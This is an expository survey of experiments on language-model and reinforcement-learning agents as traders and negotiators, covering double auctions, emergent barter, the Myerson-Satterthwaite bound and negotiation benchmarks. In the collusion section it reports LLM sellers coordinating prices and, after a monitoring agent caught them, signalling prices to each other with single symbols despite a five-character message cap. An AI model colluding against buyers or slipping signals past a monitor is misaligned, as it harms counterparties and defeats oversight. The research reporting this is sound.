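Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* by reproducing Smith's first experiment, with the same number of buyers and sellers (11 each), the same reservation prices and five rounds. All the agents in a market were copies of one model. The researchers ran ten markets each for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At each step, the software randomly picked one agent that had not yet traded in the round. The agent saw its own reservation price, the standing quotes and the full history of offers, and could then post a price or pass. A new bid had to be higher than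 the standing bid, and a new ask had to be lower than the standing ask. Each round ended after 300 steps.

| Traders | Trades per round | Share of surplus realised | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 | Average price, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5–6.2 | 79–91% | 27.6 | 11.7 | $2.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3–5.4 | 58–83% | 24.7 | 28.1 | $2.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2–3.8 | 36–67% | 20.1 | 15.6 | $1.82 |
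| Smith's subjects | 5–7 | 100% in round 5 | 11.8 | 3.5 | $2.03 |

None of the three models fully converged, though GPT-5.4 mini came closest. Its efficiency rose from 79 to 91 per cent and its price dispersion fell in most rounds, but dispersion in the fifth round was still about as high as it had been for Smith's subjects at the start. Gemini's efficiency was highest in the first round, at 83 per cent, and its prices were more scattered at the end than at the start. GPT-5.4 realised as little as 36 per cent of the surplus in one round, or about $2.70 of the $7.50.

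Missing trades explain only part of the shortfall. If the buyer with the highest valuation trades with the lowest-cost seller, the next-highest with the next-lowest, and so on, the trades are worth $2.50, $2.00, $1.50, $1.00 and $0.50. The first three would realise 80 per cent of the surplus. GPT-5.4's markets averaged about three trades a round but realised only 53 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini's markets averaged 5.8 trades, more than the five needed to realise the whole surplus, but realised 87 per cent. Unless the number of trades varied enormously from run to run, traders with little or nothing to gain must often have traded in place of those with more to gain.

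Smith's subjects knew no more about each other than the models did, yet by the fifth round they lost nothing. Losses of this size are therefore avoidable even with hidden information, and most of the shortfall seems to come from how the agents trade.

### Why the markets stall

The models usually improved a standing quote by one cent. This is attractive to an individual agent because it gains first place in the queue and gives up almost nothing, but a rival can take that place back for another cent. If the bid starts at $1.00 and the ask at $3.00, closing the gap this way takes about 200 moves, or two thirds of the round, and produces one trade.

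An agent can end this process at any time by accepting the other side's standing quote, and some models did so much more readily than others. GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the spread was close to zero, even when it could have made a good profit immediately, which is why its markets had so few trades. Gemini accepted spreads of about 50 cents on average. GPT-5.4 mini's buyers accepted spreads of about 25 cents, while its sellers mostly waited.

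Gemini's results show that readily crossing the spread is not enough for efficiency. An agent that accepts a quote 50 cents from its own side's best offer will trade at whatever price is standing, and by the last round Gemini's prices were the most scattered of the three. Scattered prices allow extramarginal traders to trade. People in Smith's experiment avoided both problems, probably because they learned from earlier rounds roughly what price to expect.

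The first quote also had an outsized influence, pulling later prices towards it even though it was arbitrary. It varied widely from run to run because the first agent had nothing to base it on. GPT-5.4 agents on the other side almost always opened at their reservation price, giving up their whole potential profit at once, although they could have opened with an ambitious price and revised it later. With GPT-5.4 mini, the pattern partly reversed, and the first side sometimes opened at its reservation price.

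Gemini was the only model whose reasoning the researchers could read. When it was about to cross the spread, its reasoning used more words about urgency and certainty, such as "waiting" and "secure", and fewer about improving and maximising. This is consistent with a trader that puts its margin first and prioritises completing the deal only later. Struski and colleagues treat this evidence as only suggestive, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its choice.

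### How far the result can be trusted

The limit of 300 steps is the most serious complication. Smith's rounds ended only when offers no longer led to trades, after one or two calls for final bids. Struski and colleagues accept that GPT-5.4 might have made more trades with more time, but argue that a market that converges slowly is inefficient until it does. How much this matters depends on how long the trades can be delayed, and software agents can often take many more steps than people. The agents were also told that orders were capped, but not at what number, and buyers were told to buy at the lowest possible price. An agent that doesn't know when the market closes can reasonably hold out longer for a better price than one that does.

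However, the cap is a poor explanation for GPT-5.4 mini's results. Its markets had about the right number of trades but still lost 13 per cent of the surplus on average. More time would not undo the trades that extramarginal traders had already made.

The table's results from three models and two companies are not enough to establish that more capable models make worse markets, and Struski and colleagues did not design the study to isolate the effect of size. GPT-5.4 bargains harder than GPT-5.4 mini, and hard bargaining on both sides prevents trades, but this difference may reflect specific habits rather than size. For example, nearly 40 per cent of the improvements by GPT-5.4 mini's buyers exceeded 25 cents, which closes the spread much faster than one-cent steps. A different prompt might lead the larger model to do the same.

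The human data come from a single session with one group of subjects. This matters less because Sunder reports that thousands of later experiments have found the same convergence in people. A more important limitation is that all the agents in each market were copies of the same model. If trading stalls mainly because the model rarely crosses the spread, adding a few agents that cross it more often might be enough to restart trading.

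An earlier replication of Smith's experiment suggests that the stopping rule matters. Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, used 22 sessions of GPT-4 as traders. They concluded that the models failed to reach equilibrium because prices showed no trend towards it. Yet every round had five or six trades, and average prices ranged only from $2.02 to $2.20. Their market closed after three final calls went unanswered, much as Smith's did, and this may have prompted deals that a fixed cap would have prevented.

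Jia and Yuan's evidence against convergence is weak. They report one series of five rounds, too few to tell whether a trend is absent or hidden by noise. Their convergence coefficients, which range from 2.67 to 20.00, are also within 1 of the difference in cents between each round's average price and $2.00. For example, the coefficient is 20.00 in the round with an average price of $2.20. The coefficients may therefore measure something other than Smith's dispersion, in which case they can't be compared with his figures.

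### Other auction rules

If one-cent steps are the main problem, models should do better in an auction that rules them out. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) tested ten models, including the newer GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in such an auction. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one price at the same time and can't revise it. The software pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. Each pair whose bid is at least as high as its ask trades at the midpoint of the two prices.

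When the agents knew how the buyers ranked by valuation and the sellers by cost, but not the actual amounts, Gemini 3.1 Pro realised 97 per cent of the surplus, compared with an average of 70 per cent in Struski and colleagues' markets. The two experiments also differ in the number of traders and in what they know, so we cannot isolate the effect of the format. But the comparison suggests that Gemini can choose sensible prices, and that its difficulties come partly from the back-and-forth of a continuous auction.

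Erdogan and colleagues then revealed everyone's exact valuations and costs, and efficiency fell.

| Model | Surplus realised knowing rankings only | Surplus realised knowing exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The submitted prices still matched the right buyers and sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, the markets would have realised nearly all the surplus. But sellers who knew how much the buyers could pay asked for more, and in nine of the ten models buyers who knew the sellers' costs offered less. If a seller with a cost of 60 asks 95 because the buyer can afford 100, and the buyer offers 65 because the seller's cost is only 60, they do not trade and a surplus of 40 is lost. Full disclosure also lowered efficiency in all six pairings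 of different models that the researchers tried, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

Some of this loss might occur even if the models traded rationally. Once everyone knows the values, many prices would suit both sides, and rational traders who get only one attempt may fail to settle on the same one.

In some markets, language models price assets more accurately than people do. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, had models trade an asset in an experiment known for producing bubbles. The asset paid an average dividend of 0.70 per period while cash earned 5 per cent, so it was worth 0.70 / 0.05 = 14 throughout. Markets of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o stayed close to that price, with mean squared errors of 0.54 and 0.79, compared with 430 for the average price in human markets. Some of the other models produced bubbles, though much smaller ones than people did. Traders in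 this experiment can calculate the right price from the instructions, whereas a trader in Smith's market has only a single reservation price and must infer the $2.00 price from what others do.

### Prices above equilibrium and collusion

Sellers collude when they coordinate to keep prices above the competitive level, so researchers often take high prices as a sign of collusion among AI agents. This assumes that agents who are not colluding would reach the competitive price, which Struski and colleagues' results put in doubt. Their agents could not send messages, but GPT-5.4 mini's average price was above $2.00 in all five rounds and Gemini's in four. GPT-5.4's was below $2.00 in three. Agents can in principle collude without messages, but GPT-5.4 mini's prices fell towards equilibrium over time, and they may have been high simply because its buyers conceded in large steps while its sellers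 conceded in small ones.

Prices also stayed above equilibrium among human traders in Smith's experiment where all sellers had the same cost. The equilibrium price was $3.10, but prices averaged $3.53 in the first round and were still at $3.32 in the fourth, with no sign that the sellers had conspired.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence of collusion among sellers. Five sellers with a cost of $80 and five buyers with a valuation of $100 traded for 30 rounds, and GPT-4.1 ran most of the traders. In some sessions, the sellers could message each other. Their asking prices in those sessions stayed above $90 and became more alike over time, and the average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages. Another model that read the sellers' private reasoning also detected more intent to coordinate when they could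 send messages.

The $90 benchmark is only the midpoint between cost and valuation. With five identical buyers and five identical sellers, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, so a price of $95 is as competitive as one of $90. Comparing sessions with and without messages is more informative, because the same model trades in both. The difference is $2.81, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

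Agrawal and colleagues also count one-cent price cuts in a quiet market as a possible signal of willingness to cooperate. In Struski and colleagues' markets, the models normally competed through cuts of this size, and GPT-5.4's buyers raised their bids in the same way. The most direct evidence is in the messages, where sellers openly discussed their pricing plans. When a monitoring agent caught them and the experimenters limited messages to five characters, some kept sending single symbols, such as a downward arrow, that other sellers could read as instructions about price.

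Prices can also drift upwards without any communication between traders. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) simulated ten households selling solar power to ten others, all represented by GPT-5 mini. Sellers could always sell to the grid at 10 cents per unit, and buyers could always buy from it at 20. Over 100 rounds the price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and had not levelled off. The researchers explain the rise by saying that each successful sale encouraged sellers to ask for slightly more, and buyers accepted because the grid was still more expensive. A much simpler learning rule, which mostly repeats whichever price has earned the most so far, settled at 16.5 cents. That rule doesn't track rivals, so it cannot punish them for undercutting, but it also ended above the 15-cent benchmark (again a midpoint).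 The volume of trade stayed high under GPT-5 mini, so the rising price moved surplus from buyers to sellers without destroying much of it.

In Agrawal and colleagues' markets, the greater loss came from trades that never happened. Each trade created $20 of surplus whatever its price, and 150 trades were possible. Dividing the sellers' total profit by their average margin gives roughly 43 trades when sellers could message each other and 80 when they could not, or about 29 and 53 per cent of the available surplus. These estimates are rough because profits varied widely between sessions, but they suggest that messaging made the sellers hold out for prices that buyers would not pay. The sellers' combined profit was also lower with messaging, averaging $451 compared with $613 without it.

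## Whether reinforcement learners discover trade

The people and language models in Smith's market started with a concept of trade. Economic models normally assume that every agent does. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) questions this assumption with a textbook example in which Alice has corn, Bob has chickens, and each wants some of what the other has. To trade, Alice must know that she would be better off with chickens, that Bob has them and wants corn, that some sequence of actions would exchange the two, and that Bob knows all this as well. A reinforcement learner that starts by acting at random has none of this knowledge.

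### Why two learners may never start

Reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an action that the agent has never taken. Agents usually find new behaviour by occasionally acting at random, and the chance of producing a particular sequence of actions this way shrinks exponentially with its length. To trade, two agents must each obtain something, keep it, get close to the other and make a suitable offer, all at the same time as the other does. If each is ready to trade 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both are ready only 0.01 per cent of the time.

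Agents also learn from failed attempts to stop trying to trade. Suppose a swap would gain each agent 7, but each attempt loses 0.5 through the time it takes. Attempts are worthwhile on average only if the other agent is also trying more than about 7 per cent of the time (0.5 / 7). If the other agent tries only 1 per cent of the time, each attempt loses 0.43 on average. Training therefore makes attempts rarer, which makes them even less worthwhile for the other agent. The two can end up never trading, although each would gain 6.5 if both tried.

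Neither agent can start trading alone, so no trade is an equilibrium, although trade is one too. Utility maximisers could in theory also fail to trade, but if they understood the rules and knew what the other wanted, each would have good reason to expect an offer. Learners that begin with random behaviour have no such reason, so the loss from failing to trade comes mainly from how they learn.

### The Fruit Market experiments

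Johanson and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind studied this problem in a simulated world called Fruit Market. Five apple farmers and five banana farmers move around a grid of fruit trees for 1,000 steps. An apple farmer standing at a ripe apple tree picks two apples immediately. At a banana tree it has only a 5 per cent chance per step of picking two bananas, so it waits 20 steps on average, but it gets a reward of 8 for eating a banana and only 1 for an apple. For banana farmers, the picking chances and rewards are reversed.

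An agent makes an offer with a single action, such as "give one apple for two bananas". There are 18 possible offers, with up to three of each fruit. When two agents within four tiles of each other have compatible offers, the software swaps the fruit in one step, so neither can cheat. An agent loses 0.25 reward for each tile it moves. If it has not eaten for 30 steps, it also loses 1 per step until it eats.

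An apple farmer that eats its own harvest gets a reward of 2 from an apple tree, or 16 from a banana tree after a long wait. If it can swap apples for bananas one for one, the apple tree is also worth 16. Even at the worst exchange rate on offer, three apples for one banana, each apple brings in 2.67, more than the 1 from eating it.

The agents were neural networks trained from scratch with a reinforcement learning algorithm called V-MPO, and each learned only from its own experience. They discovered trade early in training. Apple farmers came to pick mostly apples and eat mostly bananas, and banana farmers did the reverse.

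Prices responded to scarcity. The agents settled on three apples for three bananas when there were equal numbers of both trees, and three apples for two bananas when there were twice as many apple trees. The rules did not force these prices, since both sides gained at every available price. Increasing demand for apples by multiplying banana farmers' reward for eating them by up to five changed neither the price nor production, although one would expect these farmers to bid more.

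Prices also came to differ between regions when walls restricted movement. On a map with an apple-rich region, a mixed region and a banana-rich region, agents who could walk anywhere traded one apple for one banana everywhere on the map. Walls too thick to trade across produced three separate markets, and an apple traded for a third of a banana at one end and three bananas at the other. With thin walls, which agents could trade across but not walk through, the prices were closer together and the agents earned more in total.

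The thin walls gave agents in the middle region a chance to buy fruit where it was cheap and sell it where it was expensive. None did so until the researchers removed three quarters of the trees in that region. About half of the agents there then became merchants. They earned 22 per cent more than other apple farmers in the region, or 32 per cent more than other banana farmers. The rest might not have gained as much by copying them, because more merchants would probably have narrowed the price gap.

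The agents learned to trade but did not become fully efficient. When the researchers added an action that accepts the best nearby offer, banana farmers' average reward rose from about 1,000 to almost 1,500, and apple farmers did no worse than before. This suggests that the agents had missed possible gains when both sides had to make offers.

### What the hunger penalty does

Trade depended on details of the environment that would matter little to an agent that already understood trade.

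| Change to Fruit Market | Did the agents trade? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| No hunger penalty | Almost never |
| No hunger penalty, and farmers can pick only their own fruit | Yes, but they started later |
| Movement costs four times as much | Very little |
| Same movement cost, plus a market stall that always trades | Yes |
| Offers must match exactly | Little or none in 4 of 14 runs |
| Agents build up offers one fruit at a time | In only 4 of 14 runs |
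| Agents can only drop fruit or give it away | No |

When Johanson and colleagues removed the hunger penalty, exchange almost disappeared and the agents' total reward fell considerably. This was the most surprising effect, because the penalty can only lower an agent's reward and trained agents had avoided it almost entirely.

One possible explanation is that agents eat their fruit as soon as they pick it. An offer has no effect if the agent has nothing to give, so an agent with no fruit cannot find out what offers do. The penalty gives agents a reason to carry spare fruit. As this explanation predicts, agents trained without the penalty carried less than one fruit of each kind on average.

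The other explanation is that agents pick only what they want to eat. Without the hunger penalty, apple farmers harvested mostly bananas, which they pick slowly, so they had few apples to sell. With the penalty, relying on bananas is risky because the next one may take a long time to get, so apple farmers also pick apples, which they can get reliably.

To separate the two explanations, another experiment removed the penalty and also prevented farmers from picking the other kind of fruit. Apple farmers now had only apples, but still had no reason to save any. Even so, they learned to trade, so harvesting the wrong fruit was an important part of the problem. Trade started later than it did with the penalty, after about 30 million steps of training, and until then the agents ate almost everything immediately. That habit therefore seems to have delayed trade without preventing it. The experiment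 does not fully separate the explanations, because the restriction also raised the relative value of trade by making it the only way to get the preferred fruit.

The software in this experiment enforced every swap, so the risk of being cheated cannot explain why the agents avoided trade. They had settled into behavior that left the group worse off, and one agent could not improve matters much by making offers that nobody answered. The first welfare theorem does not apply here, because without trade there are no prices for the agents to respond to.

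### Costs, algorithms and rules of exchange

Quadrupling the penalty for movement nearly ended trade, possibly because trading was no longer worthwhile. But when Johanson and colleagues added a stall in the middle of the map that always bought and sold at a fixed price, agents facing the same penalty learned to trade. They conclude that the agents had struggled because their partners were still learning too. With the stall, only one side had to learn. The stall also had unlimited fruit and agents didn't have to search for a partner, so part of the difference may be because trading with the stall was more valuable.

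The learning algorithm matters as well. Agents trained with A2C, an older method, never learned to trade in the final version of Fruit Market. Eight of the 16 also failed at much simpler things, never scoring above −970, the score of an agent that never moves or eats. In earlier versions with smaller maps and fewer possible offers, A2C agents usually did some trading, though it often stopped for hundreds of episodes at a time. Their failure to trade in the final version is therefore weak evidence about trade in particular.

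When agents could only drop fruit or hand it over, they soon stopped doing either. A rational agent might also stop, as in the unenforced swap of compute for storage. Repeated meetings could in principle support cooperation, but an agent that gives fruit to a partner that has not yet learned to give something back loses the fruit and gets nothing for it.

### Trade without built-in swaps

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) found conditions in which agents do learn to trade by putting things down and picking them up. Four agents collect two kinds of food, fruits and greens, from opposite sides of a map. The reward is 1 per step for eating both together and 0.1 for eating only one. At night, agents are penalized heavily for being in the dark, so they gather around a campfire, where they have nothing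 else to do.

For about 45,000 rounds of training, the agents waited out each night without trading, although swapping half a unit of food would have gained each of them about 4.5. They began trading at around round 55,000. To trade, two agents stand a cell apart, each drops some food, and they change places to collect it. The distance gives each agent time to take its food back. When the researchers took control of one agent and tried to cheat its partner, the partner withdrew its offer in every pair they tested.

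As in Fruit Market, a harsher penalty made the agents better off. When Garbus and Pollack cut the penalty for darkness from 10 to 3, the agents stayed out later to gather both foods themselves, exchanged less and earned less in total. With no penalty, they sometimes dropped food they did not need, but rarely got anything in return.

The agents often learned behavior specific to one partner. When the researchers kept an agent's usual partner away from the fire, some of the new pairs traded nearly the optimal amount, but many traded nothing. So agents from separate pairs can fail to trade with each other even after all of them have learned how to trade.

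More recent reinforcement learners still have difficulty learning to exchange resources. Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Craftax*, trained teams of a miner, a forager and a warrior that could request and give resources at any distance. All rewards were shared, so no agent had a selfish reason to withhold anything. Yet most of the trained agents died of hunger or thirst, even though the forager's job was to supply food and water. Food and water benefit an agent many steps after it receives them, so it is hard to learn which action was responsible. A small immediate reward for keeping them in stock noticeably improved the results.

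How much the agents exchanged also depended on the algorithm. They traded most with MAPPO, which uses information from the whole team during training, and the miner learned to supply stone for the warrior's sword. This happened less with an algorithm that trained each agent independently, and not at all with a third called PQN. But MAPPO's final reward was slightly lower than that of the other two, so more exchange did not mean a better outcome overall. After the first billion training steps, another four billion raised MAPPO's reward by only 2 per cent of the maximum.

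### Whether language models have the same problem

Language models' training data includes descriptions of barter, prices and loans, so the models do not need to discover trade by accident. One model can also propose a swap in words and explain why it would benefit the other. In terms of the earlier example, a partner is likely from the start to respond to an attempt to trade.

Experiments that don't tell models to trade are a better test of this than markets with assigned buyers and sellers. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, placed groups of six GPT or DeepSeek agents in simulated worlds where they needed energy to keep operating. The agents could earn energy by solving cybersecurity tasks and could transfer it to each other, but had no instructions about when or why to do so. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, they made 86 transfers, including 18 loans that the borrower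 repaid within a day. Thirty of the transfers kept the recipient operating when it would otherwise have lacked the energy for its next daily charge. No reinforcement learner in the experiments above developed anything like a loan.

Agents in two of the 12 worlds made no transfers. Agents also made none in a single world without tasks, but they could transfer only energy and none of them ran out of it there, so they missed no obvious trade. The agents seem to have made transfers when they had a reason to. When Zhang and Shang made energy worthless in four other worlds by removing its effect on survival, agents made one transfer, compared with 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered.

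Language models could also face the problem of joint discovery if a trade required a convention that neither had met in training, because both would have to try the same unfamiliar thing. In ordinary exchanges, they more often fail because they stop too soon or, as in Smith's market, wait too long to accept. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of models negotiate over two resources, with each model knowing only its own valuations. In one example, the models swapped one unit of each resource when they had the least information about each other. Given some coarse information, they swapped two units of each, which doubled their total gains.

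## Bargaining when each side knows only its own valuation

A buyer who wants a low price has a reason to understate what an item is worth to it, and the seller has a similar reason to overstate its own valuation. If neither gives way, they can miss a worthwhile trade. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure lets two self-interested parties complete every worthwhile trade when each knows only its own valuation. Under those conditions, even perfectly rational agents would miss some of the gains from trade.

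### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem concerns one seller with one item and one buyer. Each knows its own valuation but only the probability distribution of the other's. The valuations are independent, and both sides care only about their average payoff. Each valuation can fall anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Under these conditions, no procedure produces trade exactly when the buyer values the item more, as long as both sides act in their own interest, take part voluntarily and receive no outside money.

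"Procedure" here includes haggling, sealed bids and any other exchange of messages and offers. The proof covers all of these by using the revelation principle. For any procedure, a mediator could ask each side for its valuation and then play that side's equilibrium strategy on its behalf. Neither side would gain by lying, because the mediator would then play the strategy for a different valuation. So whatever self-interested parties can achieve through any procedure, they can also achieve by telling such a mediator the truth. It is then enough to prove that no mediator can give both sides reason to be honest and also arrange every worthwhile trade.

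Suppose both valuations are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Let U(b) be the average payoff of a buyer with valuation b, and q(b) its chance of getting the item. A buyer with a slightly higher valuation, b + d, could claim that its valuation is b. It would get the item just as often and pay just as much, but the item would be worth d more to it. To keep this buyer honest, the mediator must give it at least what it could get by lying:

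U(b + d) ≥ U(b) + d·q(b)

A buyer with valuation b could also claim b + d, which gives U(b + d) ≤ U(b) + d·q(b + d). As d shrinks, the two conditions together imply that the buyer's payoff rises with the valuation at the rate q(b). If every worthwhile trade happens, the buyer gets the item whenever the seller's valuation is below b, which has probability b, so q(b) = b. U(b) must therefore be at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, the seller's payoff must also average at least 1/6. Together they need at least 1/3, but the surplus from all worthwhile trades averages only 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute the other 1/6.

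Efficient trade may be possible when the theorem's conditions fail. If the buyer's valuation is always above 60 and the seller's always below it, a fixed price of 60 completes every trade. A large enough subsidy also works, and a contract that the two sides sign before they learn their valuations can work too. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that ignore their own interest. Two agents that always stated their valuations truthfully and split the difference would make every worthwhile trade, although each could do better for its principal by misstating its valuation.

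### How much rational bargainers lose

Also in 1983, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a procedure in which each side submits a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. (Erdogan and colleagues applied the same rule to matched pairs of language models.) With valuations spread evenly from 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer with valuation b bids 2b/3 + 1/12 and a seller with valuation s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4. A buyer who bid slightly more would make a few extra trades but pay more in the trades it would have made anyway, and at this bid the gain and the loss cancel out.

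The bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. For example, a buyer with a valuation of 0.60 bids 0.48 and a seller with a valuation of 0.45 asks for 0.55, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 0.15.

A positive gap of d between the valuations has probability density 1 − d, so the average surplus is the integral of d(1 − d) over the gaps at which trade happens. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives 1/6, the maximum possible. The bargainers trade only when the gap is at least 1/4, and integrating from 1/4 to 1 gives 9/64, or 84 per cent of the maximum. They miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but the missed trades are those with the smallest gains.

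Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure gives self-interested bargainers more than 9/64 in this example. Several other procedures give them less, as do other equilibria of the same sealed-price procedure.

| Behaviour, with valuations spread evenly from 0 to 1 | When they trade | Average surplus | Share of maximum | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both submit their true valuations | b ≥ s | 1/6 | 100% | No |
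| Chatterjee and Samuelson's bids | b ≥ s + 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% | Yes |
| Both accept or refuse a fixed price of 1/2 | b ≥ 1/2 ≥ s | 1/8 | 75% | Yes |
| Buyer always bids 0, seller always asks for 1 | Never | 0 | 0% | Yes |

A bound of this kind is the fair comparison for learned agents. If two agents captured 84 per cent of the surplus in this example, none of the shortfall would be due to how they learned to act. Agents that captured 95 per cent would have exceeded the bound for rational agents, presumably because at least one of them gave away more than its principal would want. Training both to bargain harder could then lower their joint surplus. The 84 per cent figure is specific to this distribution of valuations, so experimenters have to calculate the bound for their own setting, which few of them do.

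### The cost of delay

Agents can also lose surplus by agreeing late. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model is the benchmark for two sides that know everything about each other. They take turns proposing how to divide a known surplus, and each round of delay multiplies both payoffs by a discount factor δ below 1. Suppose a proposer can keep a share x. The other side could refuse and keep x as the proposer in the next round, which is worth δx to it now. The proposer must therefore offer 1 − x = δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, the first proposer keeps 53 per cent and the other side immediately accepts 47 per cent. Both can predict what would follow a refusal, so neither has a reason to wait.

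Waiting can be rational when valuations are hidden. A buyer who has little to gain from a deal also loses little by delaying it, so refusing an offer is credible evidence of a low valuation. Measuring excess delay therefore requires a benchmark in which valuations are also hidden.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* has such a benchmark. A seller with a cost of 30 per unit bargains with a buyer who will resell the goods at 60. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. In equilibrium, if the buyer proposes first, the seller accepts at once. If the seller proposes first, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. Averaged over these cases, agreement takes 1.25 rounds.

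The study covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The table gives results for the 2,160 in the main experiment, where each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

| Agents | Agreement | Average rounds | Surplus captured before delay | Surplus captured after delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
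| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest tier | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Rational benchmark | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | None |

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here, because a profitable contract always exists and only the buyer has hidden information. Rational agents in the benchmark therefore capture the whole surplus before delay is counted, though the hidden information still makes them lose 3.6 per cent of it to delay. The models lost 33.8 per cent with delay included, so about 30 percentage points of their loss comes from their learned behaviour.

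Most of those 30 points depend on how much value each round of delay destroys. The experimenters assigned each side a discount factor between 0.4 and 0.9 and told both agents the factors. At 0.9, each extra round destroys 10 per cent of a side's payoff, and at 0.4 it destroys 60 per cent. With these factors, delay destroyed 21 to 34 per cent of the maximum surplus, depending on the combination. But a round between language models takes seconds, and few principals would lose 10 per cent of a deal's value in that time. The experimenters describe the discounted figures as a stress test.

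When both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, negotiations averaged 3.39 rounds and delay reduced the surplus by 21 per cent. If each round reduced the surplus by 0.1 per cent instead of 10, the same delay would reduce it by about 0.2 per cent. The larger figure is more relevant when a person has to approve every offer. Without discounting, negotiations lengthened to 4.02 rounds and the agents captured about as much surplus as before.

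Part of the delay comes from sellers' opening offers. Buyers who moved first asked for quantities that suited their demand, averaging 78 units when it was high and 42 when it was low. Sellers who moved first proposed about 60 units, which suited neither kind of buyer. The benchmark seller instead makes an offer that only one kind of buyer will accept, so it learns from a refusal that it faces the other kind.

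The loss-making contracts came mainly from two older models, GPT-4o-mini (36.2 per cent of its negotiations) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0 per cent). In 109 of the 138 contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn by reselling the goods. A price floor is enough to protect a seller with a known cost, but software that protects the buyer also has to calculate expected sales for each quantity. These contracts reduced joint surplus only slightly, since overpayment mostly moves money from the buyer to the seller.

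### Joint surplus and one side's share

How well an agent serves its principal in a negotiation does not show whether the negotiation wasted surplus. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the factor most strongly associated with efficiency was different from the one most strongly associated with how the surplus was divided. The models' capability tier accounted for 66 per cent of the explained variation in efficiency but only 8 per cent of the explained variation in the buyer's share. The assigned discount factors accounted for 7 per cent and 90 per cent, respectively. However, all the factors together explained only 7 per cent of the total variation in efficiency and 15 per cent of the total variation in shares.

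The division of the surplus also differed by developer. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer received an average of 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. All nine models divided the surplus more equally than the benchmark, perhaps because of a norm of fairness. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, the buyer's share was 13 per cent in the benchmark but 40 per cent with the models.

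Delay can benefit one side even when it leaves the pair worse off overall. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, they took 0.43 rounds longer to agree than when the roles were reversed, and GPT-5.2 earned an average profit of $931 compared with GPT-5-mini's $680. More capable agents also got better prices in Project Deal, a marketplace that Anthropic ran for its employees. An operator that judged agents by profit alone would favour the agent that holds out.

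Some benchmarks measure only one side's share. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, in which 13 models each bargained over a price in 1,800 negotiations with a simulated partner. When a worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4o-mini reached one 52 per cent of the time, and the other 12 models did so at least 95 per cent of the time. Those 12 each captured between 52 and 69 per cent of the available surplus for themselves. The benchmark's term for this share is "surplus efficiency", but it doesn't measure joint surplus.

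When two sides bargain over the price of a single item, their joint surplus depends only on whether they trade. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, reached a deal in 99.9 per cent of the cases where one was feasible and captured 52 per cent of the surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a deal in 99.3 per cent and captured 69 per cent. Doubao therefore wasted slightly less of the joint surplus, but Claude secured a much larger share for its principal.

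Agreement was also easy to reach in TERMS-Bench. The simulated partner moves steadily towards its reservation price and walks away only from offers that would lose it money. Even a fixed rule that concedes 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer reached a deal 99.9 per cent of the time. This doesn't contradict the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, because the partner isn't trying to maximise its own payoff.

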